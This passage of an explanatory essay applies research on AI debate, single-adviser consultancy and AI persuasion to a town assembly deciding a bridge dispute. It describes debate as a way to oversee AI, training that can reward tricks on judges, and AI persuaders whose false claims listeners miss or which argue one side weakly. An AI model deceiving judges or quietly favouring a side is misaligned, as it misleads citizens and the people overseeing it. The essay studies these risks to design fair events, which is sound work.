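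In the fourth row, unlike the others, the opponent does speak up. Members hear one advocate say four minutes and the other say thirty seconds, and they cannot tell who is right. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) models advisers who can misreport the facts but face a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. When the penalty is prohibitively high, the decision maker can rely on the rivals and always choose correctly. When it is lower, the advisers can give conflicting advice. For Aldermouth, this means the advocates' claims should come with documents that members can open.

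Organizers can also raise the penalty, perhaps by having a moderator read out every confirmed falsehood before the vote. If the closure advocate lost 26 points when exposed instead of 13, it would do better to admit the delay whenever the chance of exposure was above 23 percent.

These premises concern what the advocates know and want, not how well they argue. One advocate may be more persuasive or may benefit from speaking last, which can distort the result even when neither hides anything.

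### Rivals who describe only their own plan

The rules of the event can undo the benefit of competition. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient, and each company can either reveal which patients its drug works for or reveal nothing. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well.

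If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25 percent of patients. If both do, each sells to 34 percent, because the cautious patients start buying. But if only one does, it sells to 20 percent and its silent rival sells to 40 percent, because most patients learn that the revealing company's drug won't work for them and the less cautious ones switch. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, and patients learn nothing. If the two companies colluded, they would tell patients more, because each sells more when both reveal than when neither does.

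The result changes if each company can also test its rival's drug. Each then wants to reveal the weaknesses of the other's drug, and together they can reveal all the information about both.

A mini-public could easily adopt the bad rule by accident, because "Each advocate will present its own plan" sounds courteous and avoids attacks. Under that rule, only the closure advocate talks about closure. Aldermouth should instead let each advocate examine the other's plan and give both advocates the documents for both plans.

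### How an AI debate works

People train AI systems partly by judging what they do, and some of it is too complicated for a person to judge directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following procedure for such cases:

1. Two AI agents receive a question or a proposed action.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
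4. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both keep training by playing against each other.

A judge who knows less than the agents can still judge a debate between them because it narrows as it goes on. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as zooming in on a claim that is easy to verify. Suppose the closure advocate says its plan would save £9 million, and the repair advocate disputes only the budget line for diverting buses. The closure advocate cites the bus contract, the repair advocate points to a clause about extra mileage, and the members only have to read that clause. They don't check the other 39 lines because the repair advocate had a reason to attack them and chose not to.

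Irving and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks a single written answer can handle the class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could handle the class called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes questions such as who wins certain board games, where a full justification would have to cover every possible line of play. In a debate, the judge only has to follow the one line the debaters choose. Because the result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, it shows what debate could achieve in theory and doesn't establish how well it works with real systems and audiences.

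In the first experiment, two agents competed to convince a judge about images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The judge could see this evidence for itself, which would not be possible with a forecast of next year's trade in Aldermouth.

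The proposal also relies on training to penalize deception. An agent that loses whenever its opponent exposes it should learn to stop deceiving. An organizer who tells two copies of an ordinary chatbot to disagree skips that training. Neither copy is penalized if members catch it in a falsehood, so it will avoid falsehoods only as far as its earlier training led it to. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training of this kind helps judges. But the agent that convinces the judge wins, so training can also reward tricks that work on judges.

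### Human debaters first, then AI

Early results were discouraging. In 2022, researchers found that debates of one or two rounds did not help people answer hard questions about a text they had not read.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates and skilled human debaters, many from a university debating team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. Each defended one of two answers to a question about it and could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both debaters and decided when to end the debate.

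The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. They assigned that expert the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in 25. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges' accuracy did not clearly differ, at 78 percent in 87 debates and 80 percent in 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers, so judges had little need for an opponent to point out the flaws.

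In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest expert. Adding an opponent should fix this problem, and in debates it mostly did. But in 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of evidence that was in the story. In a third of these debates, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing sides, leaving no time for a reply. An organizer can prevent early stopping by fixing the number of rounds in advance.

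In 2024, other teams found that judges became more accurate as AI debaters got stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that judges with a single consultant instead made more mistakes as consultants got stronger, because they agreed with them more often. If both trends continue, an opposing AI becomes more valuable as AI advisers improve. The gains from debate came mainly from tests in which the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Without such a text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

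### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong opinions. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles.

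Participants gave a first answer, then either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate the claim or questioned one copy that argued for an assigned answer. The advocates had reference sources to cite. Each session had three rounds, in which participants could question the advocates, and took about 11 minutes. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. The final gap of 10 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the 448 sessions provide less evidence than 448 separate people would, because each person judged several claims. Most of the advantage came from people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1 percent after debate and 55.9 percent after consultancy. Among sceptics, it was 69.0 and 64.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

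The consultancy average combines two very different situations. Judges ended up right about 84 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and about 37 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the falsehood. These figures are calculated from the results that Rahman and colleagues list for each type of session. With debate, judges were right 70 percent of the time, much more often than when they heard only a misleading consultant. They did better still when they heard only a truthful consultant, because nobody was arguing for the wrong answer.

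On these numbers, a single adviser would beat a debate if it argued for the truth more than about 70 percent of the time. The true threshold may differ, since people might trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right. But the estimate suggests that organizers could lose accuracy by staging a debate on a well-documented fact, such as the strength of the bridge. Debate is more useful when they have reason to suspect that an adviser is biased.

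Debate also left people with a better sense of how much they knew. The Brier score measures the gap between stated confidence and the truth, and lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they questioned a single adviser. Always answering "fifty-fifty" would have scored 0.25, which is better than participants did after consultancy.

### Claims about unfamiliar science

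*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 participants. The researchers chose subjects on which most people have only vague beliefs, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and the laboratory synthesis of "mirror" molecules. In one question, participants had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then gave up.

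Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. Participants in the debate group read the finished debate and could not ask questions, while those in the consultancy group exchanged messages with a single advocate. The advocates had no reference library or hidden text and relied only on what the model had learned in training.

| Procedure | Sample | Right before | Right after |
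|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioning one consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Reading a debate, then judging a related claim | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote after a debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence after a debate | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the 92 people who read a debate and then judged the same claim, 19 moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way. This gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, 16 people moved toward the truth and 18 moved away from it. The result for related claims could be chance, so it is unclear whether people learned about the subject or only about the claim they read about.

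The gain from 41.3 percent is impressive, but the final 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. With 92 people, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the true figure could be 50. The debate group also started 10 points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The difference between the final scores, 57.6 percent for debate and 48.8 percent for consultancy, is small enough to be chance. The main evidence for debate is the number of people it corrected and the agreement with the larger COVID-19 study.

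The consultancy group grew more confident without becoming more accurate. Its average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while that of people who read a debate rose from 58 to 68. An assembly that surveyed its members after a session with one AI adviser might see the same rise in confidence and mistake it for learning.

Weighted voting gave the best result, but no groups actually voted. The researchers later sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and calculated what each group would have decided. Taking a majority should improve accuracy somewhat even without weighting. If three people judge independently and each has a 58 percent chance of being right, their majority will be right about 62 percent of the time. Giving more weight to confident people's answers added another 3 points, which is well within the margin of error for 72 groups.

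In another of the experiments, real discussion did not improve accuracy. Participants read a debate and then talked about it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before they talked and 62.2 percent afterwards, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. A short online chat among strangers is too different from a moderated weekend for this to be evidence against mini-publics, but the result does suggest that Aldermouth should record members' private judgments straight after the debate as well as at the end.

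Neither recent study establishes why debate helped. Their baseline is a single advocate who is wrong half the time, so people in the debate groups had two advantages, hearing both cases and hearing each side answer the other. *Confirmation bias* describes a better comparison from earlier work, called double consultancy, in which the judge gets an argument for each answer. It was the strongest baseline its inventors tried. If that also holds for residents, a printed page with a good case for each side might provide much of the benefit of a live debate, and a board could vet it.

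### When there is no right answer

All these experiments score people against an answer key. Carro and colleagues left out politically divisive subjects because many have no agreed answer, so a change of mind would not show that anyone's judgment had improved. They plan to study such questions separately, with other measures.

Members can be right or wrong about some parts of the Aldermouth dispute, such as the cost of the repair, the length of the ambulance delay and the number of shops that shut in the nearby town. Organizers can expect debate to help with these questions about as much as it did in the experiments. But facts alone cannot settle whether quiet streets are worth slower journeys.

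An opponent also has less to expose in a dispute about values. If the closure advocate speaks of giving the bridge back to people, the repair advocate can't show that this is false. It can only offer another frame, and members may not weigh the two against each other. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater might get a judge to commit to a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. This could happen even if every factual claim in the debate were true.

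Organizers therefore need to measure something other than accuracy, such as whether members know both cases. Before the debate, each camp could write five questions whose answers it thinks every voter should know. Organizers would report scores on the two sets separately, because a member who gets all five of the closure camp's questions right and one of the repair camp's has the same total as a member who gets three right in each, but only the second knows both cases.

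A quiz on the facts may not be enough, because someone can recall the four-minute delay and still not see why it worries people. Members could also write the best argument they can for the plan they oppose, and supporters of that plan would mark it without knowing who wrote it. This takes more work than a quiz, but it tests whether members understand why their neighbours disagree.

Another possible test is whether members' views hold up under further argument. Suppose 60 percent favour closure after the debate. A week later, the organizers show half the members a new argument for closure and the other half a new argument for the full repair. If support for closure stays between 57 and 63 percent in both groups, the debate probably covered most of what matters to people. If support hardly moves in the group shown the argument for closure but drops to 40 percent in the other, the debate left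 out something important in favour of the repair. With 50 members, only a swing about that large would stand out from chance.

Stable views can be misleading, because members may simply be stubborn. People in the consultancy groups became more confident without becoming more accurate, and people like that might resist a good new argument. Organizers should look for members who know both sides' arguments and whose views also stay stable. The new arguments should come from people outside the debate, because a model that left out an argument the first time may well leave it out again.

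### Facts that neither advocate mentions

Rival advocates can stay silent about awkward facts, just as opposed members of a vetting board can, even in a debate that does well on every measure above. For example, if both advocates' cost estimates are too low, one that attacks its rival's figure invites the same attack on its own. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when advisers speak in turn, each may withhold something it would like people to know because it expects the other to respond with something worse.

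As with a briefing, someone with no stake in the outcome can ask about what both sides leave out. Members could also ask each advocate which cost most weakens its case. A third advocate, arguing for the weight limit, would have reason to challenge both figures, though it might leave out costs of its own option.

Very long arguments cause a different problem. The closure advocate's trade forecast might come from a traffic model with 200 assumptions, one of which is badly wrong. If the repair advocate can check only ten of them, it has a one-in-20 chance of checking the bad one. It may have good reason to doubt the forecast and still be unable to say where the error is. Researchers call arguments like this "obfuscated", and Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal for a debate procedure meant to reduce them.

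Unlike a human volunteer, an AI opponent may be able to check all 200 assumptions overnight. But it then has to explain the error to members who have perhaps five minutes to follow it. Economic theory often sets this difficulty aside. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no adviser can drown out the others with useless messages, and that listeners can process everything without effort. Michael and colleagues expect that some arguments will be too complex for the judge, and hope that judges will then stay uncertain rather than be misled. Aldermouth could require each advocate to name the few assumptions that most affect its result. Changing one of these on a screen in the hall would let members see how far the forecast moves.

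The advocates may also miss the same facts. Both recent studies used two copies of a single model, which is the cheapest way to stage a debate and probably how a town would do it. Mentioning the dialysis patients from upriver, for example, would strengthen the case for repair, but the repair advocate can't mention them if the model never comes across that fact.

If each advocate has a 30 percent chance of missing the patients and their misses are independent, both will miss them 9 percent of the time. If the misses have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both miss them is 0.09 + 0.21*r*. That is about 26 percent at a correlation of 0.8 and 30 percent at a correlation of 1, where the second advocate adds no protection. Opposite instructions should lower the correlation for facts that plainly help one side, because each copy looks for different things, but they do little to help when a fact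 is missing from everything the model has read.

The experiments scored whether judges chose the right answer, not what both advocates had left out, so they don't measure this correlation. Carro and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from panels of AI judges. When all the judges ran on one model and most began with the same false belief, a majority vote preserved the error, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't help. When seven judges ran on a mixture of models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Panels of seven copies of one model went from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a drop that could be chance. The mixed judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the mixture of models may not explain the whole improvement. These results are about judges, but advocates built on one model could plausibly fail in the same way.

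Copies of one model may also agree too readily. Carro and colleagues required each advocate to keep to its assigned position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward a shared view and express it in different words. That drift might be a good sign on a factual question, but in Aldermouth it could mean that a model slanted toward closure makes both the case for closure and a weak case against it.

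Models from two developers should overlap less, as with the tools that board members use to check a draft. Letting people from each camp brief their own advocate would probably help more. For example, a nurse who knows the dialysis patients can supply a fact that no model would find online.

Organizers could also measure the problem before the event by putting 20 relevant facts into a large file of council documents, giving the file to both advocates, running the debate several times and counting the facts that neither side ever mentions. If two copies of one model leave out seven facts and two different models leave out three, the town can decide whether covering four more facts is worth the price of a second model.

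## When one AI advocate is more persuasive than its rival

A second model may find facts that the first one misses, but it may also argue better or worse than the first. If Aldermouth's closure advocate is much more persuasive than its repair advocate, members may choose closure even if both advocates told the truth and had time to reply.

An advocate can have an advantage for several reasons. It may run on a better model, or write more words faster. Its position may be easier to argue for. The model may already lean toward that position, or refuse to defend the opposite one. It may also get the last word. Organizers can remove some of these advantages with a simple rule, but an advocate with a better case should keep that advantage.

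### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference the persuader makes. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners. In three of the experiments, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a 100-point scale, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

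| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research, and their choice of issues | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
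| AI | Six models | An instruction to persuade with information | 13.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the gap between the AI and the elite debaters at 4.6 or 6.0 points, depending on the method. The 5.6-point difference between the two figures is inexact because they come from slightly different analyses. The debaters included four world champions and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, yet none of the human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

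Debaters' persuasive effect rose by about 1 point after coaching, which could be due to chance. The coaching tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. The sums were small and the researchers supplied the money, but the result shows that the AI's advantage isn't limited to questionnaire answers.

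### More words, faster

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, range −1.7 to +1.6).

The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Consistent with this, the limits lowered listeners' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, but lowered their ratings of how understood they felt and how enjoyable the AI was to talk to by only 6 or 7.

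Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes largely from the amount of information it supplies. That is plausible, but the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the number of claims debaters made per conversation by about 1.6, or 54 percent, which implies that coached debaters made only four or five. They matched the persuasiveness of an AI that made 12, so their individual claims may have been more persuasive. The researchers limited length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show whether a word limit alone would have been enough.

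### Falsehoods that listeners miss

Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. So an advocate that runs out of true claims could keep persuading with false ones unless an opponent or moderator objects, and neither was present in these conversations.

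Most of the persuasion had worn off when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is more reassuring for a town that holds a referendum a year after its debate than for a mini-public whose members vote that afternoon, when the effect is near its strongest.

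### Two candidates and one set of instructions

Equally capable advocates can also have unequal effects because they have different cases to make. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of two candidates. The chatbots' instructions differed only in which candidate to support. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so openly labelling an advocate doesn't stop it from persuading people.

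*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes an experiment run about two months before the 2024 American presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. The experiment can't show whether the Harris chatbot was the better advocate, because the two chatbots talked to different people. Trump voters may have been easier to move, or people may have had more to learn about Harris, who had entered the race only weeks earlier.

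The difference in accuracy was clearer. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Trump chatbot's statements scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbot's. Lin and colleagues then had 12 other models write opening replies to some of the same participants, and the gap appeared in every model, averaging about 49 points. Chatbots for the right-leaning candidates were also less accurate in similar experiments in Canada and Poland, but by only about 5 or 6 points. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, accuracy didn't clearly differ between the two sides. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) suggests that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge. If so, the imbalance depends on the subject, and organizers can't assume that a model that was even-handed on one issue will be even-handed on another.

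Less accurate chatbots weren't always less persuasive. In Canada, people who talked to the chatbot for the Conservative candidate, Pierre Poilievre, were 9.8 points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to its rival. The equivalent figure for the Liberal, Mark Carney, was 8.4 points. Giving both advocates the same rule can also weaken one more than the other. When the researchers told both chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the shift toward Poilievre shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5, while the shift toward Carney didn't change significantly.

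### Which model, with which instructions

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The issues were cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants and a higher minimum wage. The study measured the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side, so its results aren't directly comparable with average movements on a 100-point scale.

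In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. If Aldermouth gave Claude to the closure camp and Grok to the repair camp, it might give closure an advantage of several points. But the ranking depended heavily on the instructions. Half of the chatbots were told only to persuade, while the other half were also told to rely on information.

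| Model | Effect with plain instructions | Effect when told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranked first with plain instructions and last with the other instructions. The margins of error are wide, so the exact order is uncertain. But an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, showed a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 points to 12.7. Giving two different models identical instructions is therefore not equal treatment. Each camp should be free to write its own advocate's instructions, and both should get the same number of trial runs.

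Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies and found no clear link between the use of explicit sources and numbers and how much people changed their views. In the 2025 British experiments, by contrast, using facts was the most persuasive strategy. The strongest link Chen and colleagues found was with calls to action, such as suggesting that the person contact a politician. This link may not be causal, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest action to somebody who has already started to agree.

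All four models had larger effects when they argued for these policies than against them. Claude's effects were 26.2 points when arguing for them and 11.8 points when arguing against. As in the American election experiment, the two advocates faced different audiences. The chatbots always opposed the participant's starting view, so people who disliked the policies heard the case for them and people who liked them heard the case against.

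Every chatbot in the first experiment argued its assigned position, and so did every chatbot in the second, with one exception, when Claude discussed both sides instead. Both issues are ordinary party disputes, and models may be less willing to argue about others. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could give one side an advantage in public contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A model could also agree to argue a position but do so weakly. Chen and colleagues found that people changed their views less in conversations where the chatbot hedged and acknowledged tradeoffs. If Aldermouth's model hedges only when it argues for the full repair, a test for refusals won't reveal the problem.

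### A model's own leaning, and the last word

Some models answer a disputed question the same way almost every time, even when it is reworded. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a leaning makes a model a better advocate for one side. The researchers found 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions on which four models each gave consistent answers. The models then debated in pairs, with three turns of about 200 words each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

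All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the position they already leaned toward. But in blind comparisons of single arguments, GPT-5 preferred those that went against the leaning of the model that wrote them, and rated them clearer and more relevant. An organizer who checks only how well each side's case is written could therefore mistake the less persuasive advocate for the more persuasive one.

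This is weak evidence about human audiences. The judge picked the same position in about 85 percent of the debates on a given question, regardless of who argued for it, so it probably had leanings. If the debaters shared those leanings, as is likely for models trained on similar text, the positions they favoured would have won partly because the judge already agreed.

The models also differed in skill, with OpenAI's o3 winning more than 70 percent of its debates. When the second speaker in each round could read the first speaker's message before replying, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which both models wrote their messages for each round before seeing the other's. Aldermouth could copy this format, although each advocate would have to wait a round to answer a new point, and neither could answer the other's closing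 statement.

Speaking first also has advantages. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), AI agents played Democrats, Republicans and neutral participants, and the first speaker's party influenced the direction of the debate. The Republican agents also drifted toward neutral positions, while the other agents largely kept their original positions. If one advocate in Aldermouth drifted this way, it would gradually stop defending its plan.

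### If opposite effects simply added up

In the persuasion experiments with human listeners, each person encountered only one advocate. Nobody encountered both the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots, or both the AI and a debater. The simplest guess is that opposing effects add when advocates compete, so if one alone would shift opinion by 12.9 points and its rival alone would shift it by 8.3 points the other way, the net shift would be 4.6 points toward the first advocate's side.

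Suppose Aldermouth's members start with an average agreement of 50 out of 100 with closing the bridge to cars, with scores on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25. Members vote for closure if their final score is above 50. An AI argues for closure, and who argues for the full repair varies across the table. The AI's effect is 12.9 points here because that estimate comes from the same analysis as the estimates for human advocates.

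| Repair advocate | Its effect | Net shift toward closure | Vote for closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally persuasive AI | 12.9 | 0 | 50% |
| An elite debater | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57% |
| A member of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | 63% |

The AI would turn a tie into a comfortable win against a shopkeeper with no training. This is only a calculation, and the real shift could be larger or smaller.

The more persuasive advocate's advantage could be larger in a debate because advocates reply to each other. If an AI makes 37 claims and a shopkeeper arguing against it has time to answer five, 32 go unanswered, while the AI can answer everything the shopkeeper says. The advantage could also be smaller, because hearing an opponent makes people more cautious. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, people with mainstream views changed their answer in 38 percent of sessions with a single adviser and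 in 24 percent of debates. Among sceptics the figures were 35 and 28 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. One good rebuttal might also discredit an advocate that had been winning by making more claims.

The result also depends on members' initial views. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among listeners who began fairly opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable, perhaps because the second group had less room to become more favourable. The same mismatch would therefore matter more in a town that initially opposed closure.

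In the debates about COVID-19 and unfamiliar science, two AI advocates argued before the same lay judges, but the advocates were copies of one model and the questions had right answers. These experiments therefore don't show how a policy dispute turns out when one advocate is stronger. Carro and colleagues matched unequal models on disputed questions, but they used an AI judge.

### Equal limits on words and time

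A limit on length and speed has the best evidence behind it, since it removed the AI's lead over coached debaters. But those debaters had an effect of 9.7 points, so an AI that matched them would still be about 5 points ahead of an ordinary member of the public, and the shopkeeper would remain at a disadvantage.

Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length of each message, but the AI's conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. Multiplying these by the average message length gives roughly 350 words for the AI and 280 for the debaters. Aldermouth should limit the total length of a conversation as well as the length of each message.

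Asking a model to be brief isn't enough either. The models followed the word target only loosely, so the researchers reset it every day to correct the average. If the intended average was 51 words, a model that averaged 61 in the first half of the study would get a target of 41 for the second. Correcting the average later works for an experiment, but members would already have heard the longer messages, so a town needs software that cuts the advocate off at the word limit.

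One drawback of limits is that people felt they learned less from the limited AI. Limits also affect the two sides unequally if one position takes longer to explain. It takes six words to say "Closing the bridge saves £9 million" and many more to explain what the saving leaves out. Cutting the number of turns can be unfair too. In the American election experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot's statements became more accurate as the conversation went on, so members who heard only its first message would have heard it at its least accurate.

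### One model on both sides, or two that swap

Using the same model for both advocates makes them equally fast and gives them the same general skill, but it doesn't correct the model's leaning or fill gaps in its knowledge. Lin and colleagues used the same models to advocate for both candidates, and the advocates still differed greatly in accuracy.

Organizers who want to use two models can have them swap sides. In half of the small groups, model A argues for closure and model B for the full repair, and in the other half they do the reverse. Suppose the two plans have equally good cases, effects add, and A is generally 4 points more persuasive than B. Suppose also that both models lean toward closure, so A is 2 points more persuasive than usual when it argues for closure and 2 points less when it argues for repair. For B, the difference is 1 point each way.

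- With A arguing for closure, the group moves 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 points toward closure.
- With B arguing for closure, it moves −4 + 1 + 2 = −1, or 1 point toward repair.
- The average across the groups is 3 points toward closure.

Swapping has cancelled the difference in skill, but the remaining 3 points come entirely from the models' leanings. Organizers who saw only the average might easily mistake it for the strength of the case. Opposite leanings would at least partly cancel, which is a reason to choose models that disagree about the bridge when asked directly.

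Swapping sides also balances the debate only across all the groups combined. Each group still hears an uneven debate, and its members take the resulting opinions into their discussion. A plenary session has only one audience, so the models can't swap unless the organizers hold the debate twice.

### Checking claims before members hear them

Since listeners rarely notice false claims, somebody else has to check for them. At two minutes per claim, a person would need about 75 minutes to check the 37 claims in one 14-minute conversation, so the first check would have to be automatic. For a single debate in front of the whole assembly, people could check the advocates' prepared statements the night before.

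Both camps need to trust the checker, particularly if it rejects more claims from one of them. Lin and colleagues faced this problem when their software rated the pro-Trump chatbot less accurate. On a separate set of articles, the software's ratings correlated at 0.79 with those of professional fact-checkers. They also showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, whose average rating for each verdict leaned towards agreement. Aldermouth could similarly ask a few shopkeepers and cyclists to rate a sample of verdicts before the event.

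Fact-checking makes the advocates' individual sentences equally truthful, but it doesn't limit how many true claims each advocate makes or prevent either from leaving things out. If the checker only deletes false claims, the less accurate side is also left with fewer arguments. That seems fair when the advocate invented the false claims, but less fair when the model lacked information about that side. Letting the advocate replace a rejected claim with a true one would help.

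### People with AI assistants

Organizers could also keep human advocates and give each an AI assistant. The shopkeeper would choose what to argue and answer for it in public, while the assistant searched the council's files and suggested replies. This gives an untrained volunteer much better access to evidence and preserves personal responsibility, which an AI advocate lacks.

The coached debaters' experience suggests modest expectations, but it didn't test this idea. They could study the AI's replies only beforehand. During the conversations they couldn't paste in text, and they couldn't start typing until the listener had replied. With live assistance and permission to paste, a human advocate could produce as much text as the AI, but only by passing on another AI's messages, which would make the event a contest between two AI systems again.

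Holding the debate aloud may narrow this gap without a special rule. Most people can say 54 words in under half a minute, much faster than the debaters typed them, and an AI voice can't go much faster if members are to follow it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and they note that rapport and standing may matter more face to face. The side with the better speaker or the better assistant would still have an advantage.

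### Should both sides be equally persuasive?

For a question with a right answer, it would be a mistake to test the two advocates on a trial audience and adjust them until they are equally persuasive. When a single adviser in the COVID-19 study argued against a person's first answer, a correct adviser moved people from the wrong answer to the right one 75 percent of the time, while an incorrect adviser moved people from the right answer to the wrong one 51 percent of the time. Both advisers were copies of GPT-4o. The groups of listeners differed, but much of the gap probably reflects the advantage of arguing for the right answer. To equalize the two advisers, an organizer would have to make the truthful one less persuasive or help the other mislead people.

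The same applies to policies, even when no one can look up the correct answer. If the full repair is the better plan by most residents' own standards, a fair debate should move more people toward it. Forcing the two advocates to be equally persuasive would produce a tie that gives residents no information about the bridge.

Aldermouth should therefore equalize conditions unrelated to the merits, such as the model, word count, time, order and access to documents, and accept an unequal result. But a model's leaning is hard to distinguish from a better case, as the swapped models showed. One way to tell them apart is to ask the people who know each case best. Before the event, the shopkeepers could read the repair advocate's statements and the cyclists could read the closure advocate's. Each group could then list the arguments it would have made that its advocate left out. If the shopkeepers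 list eight and the cyclists list one, the repair advocate needs better instructions, regardless of its effect on a trial audience.

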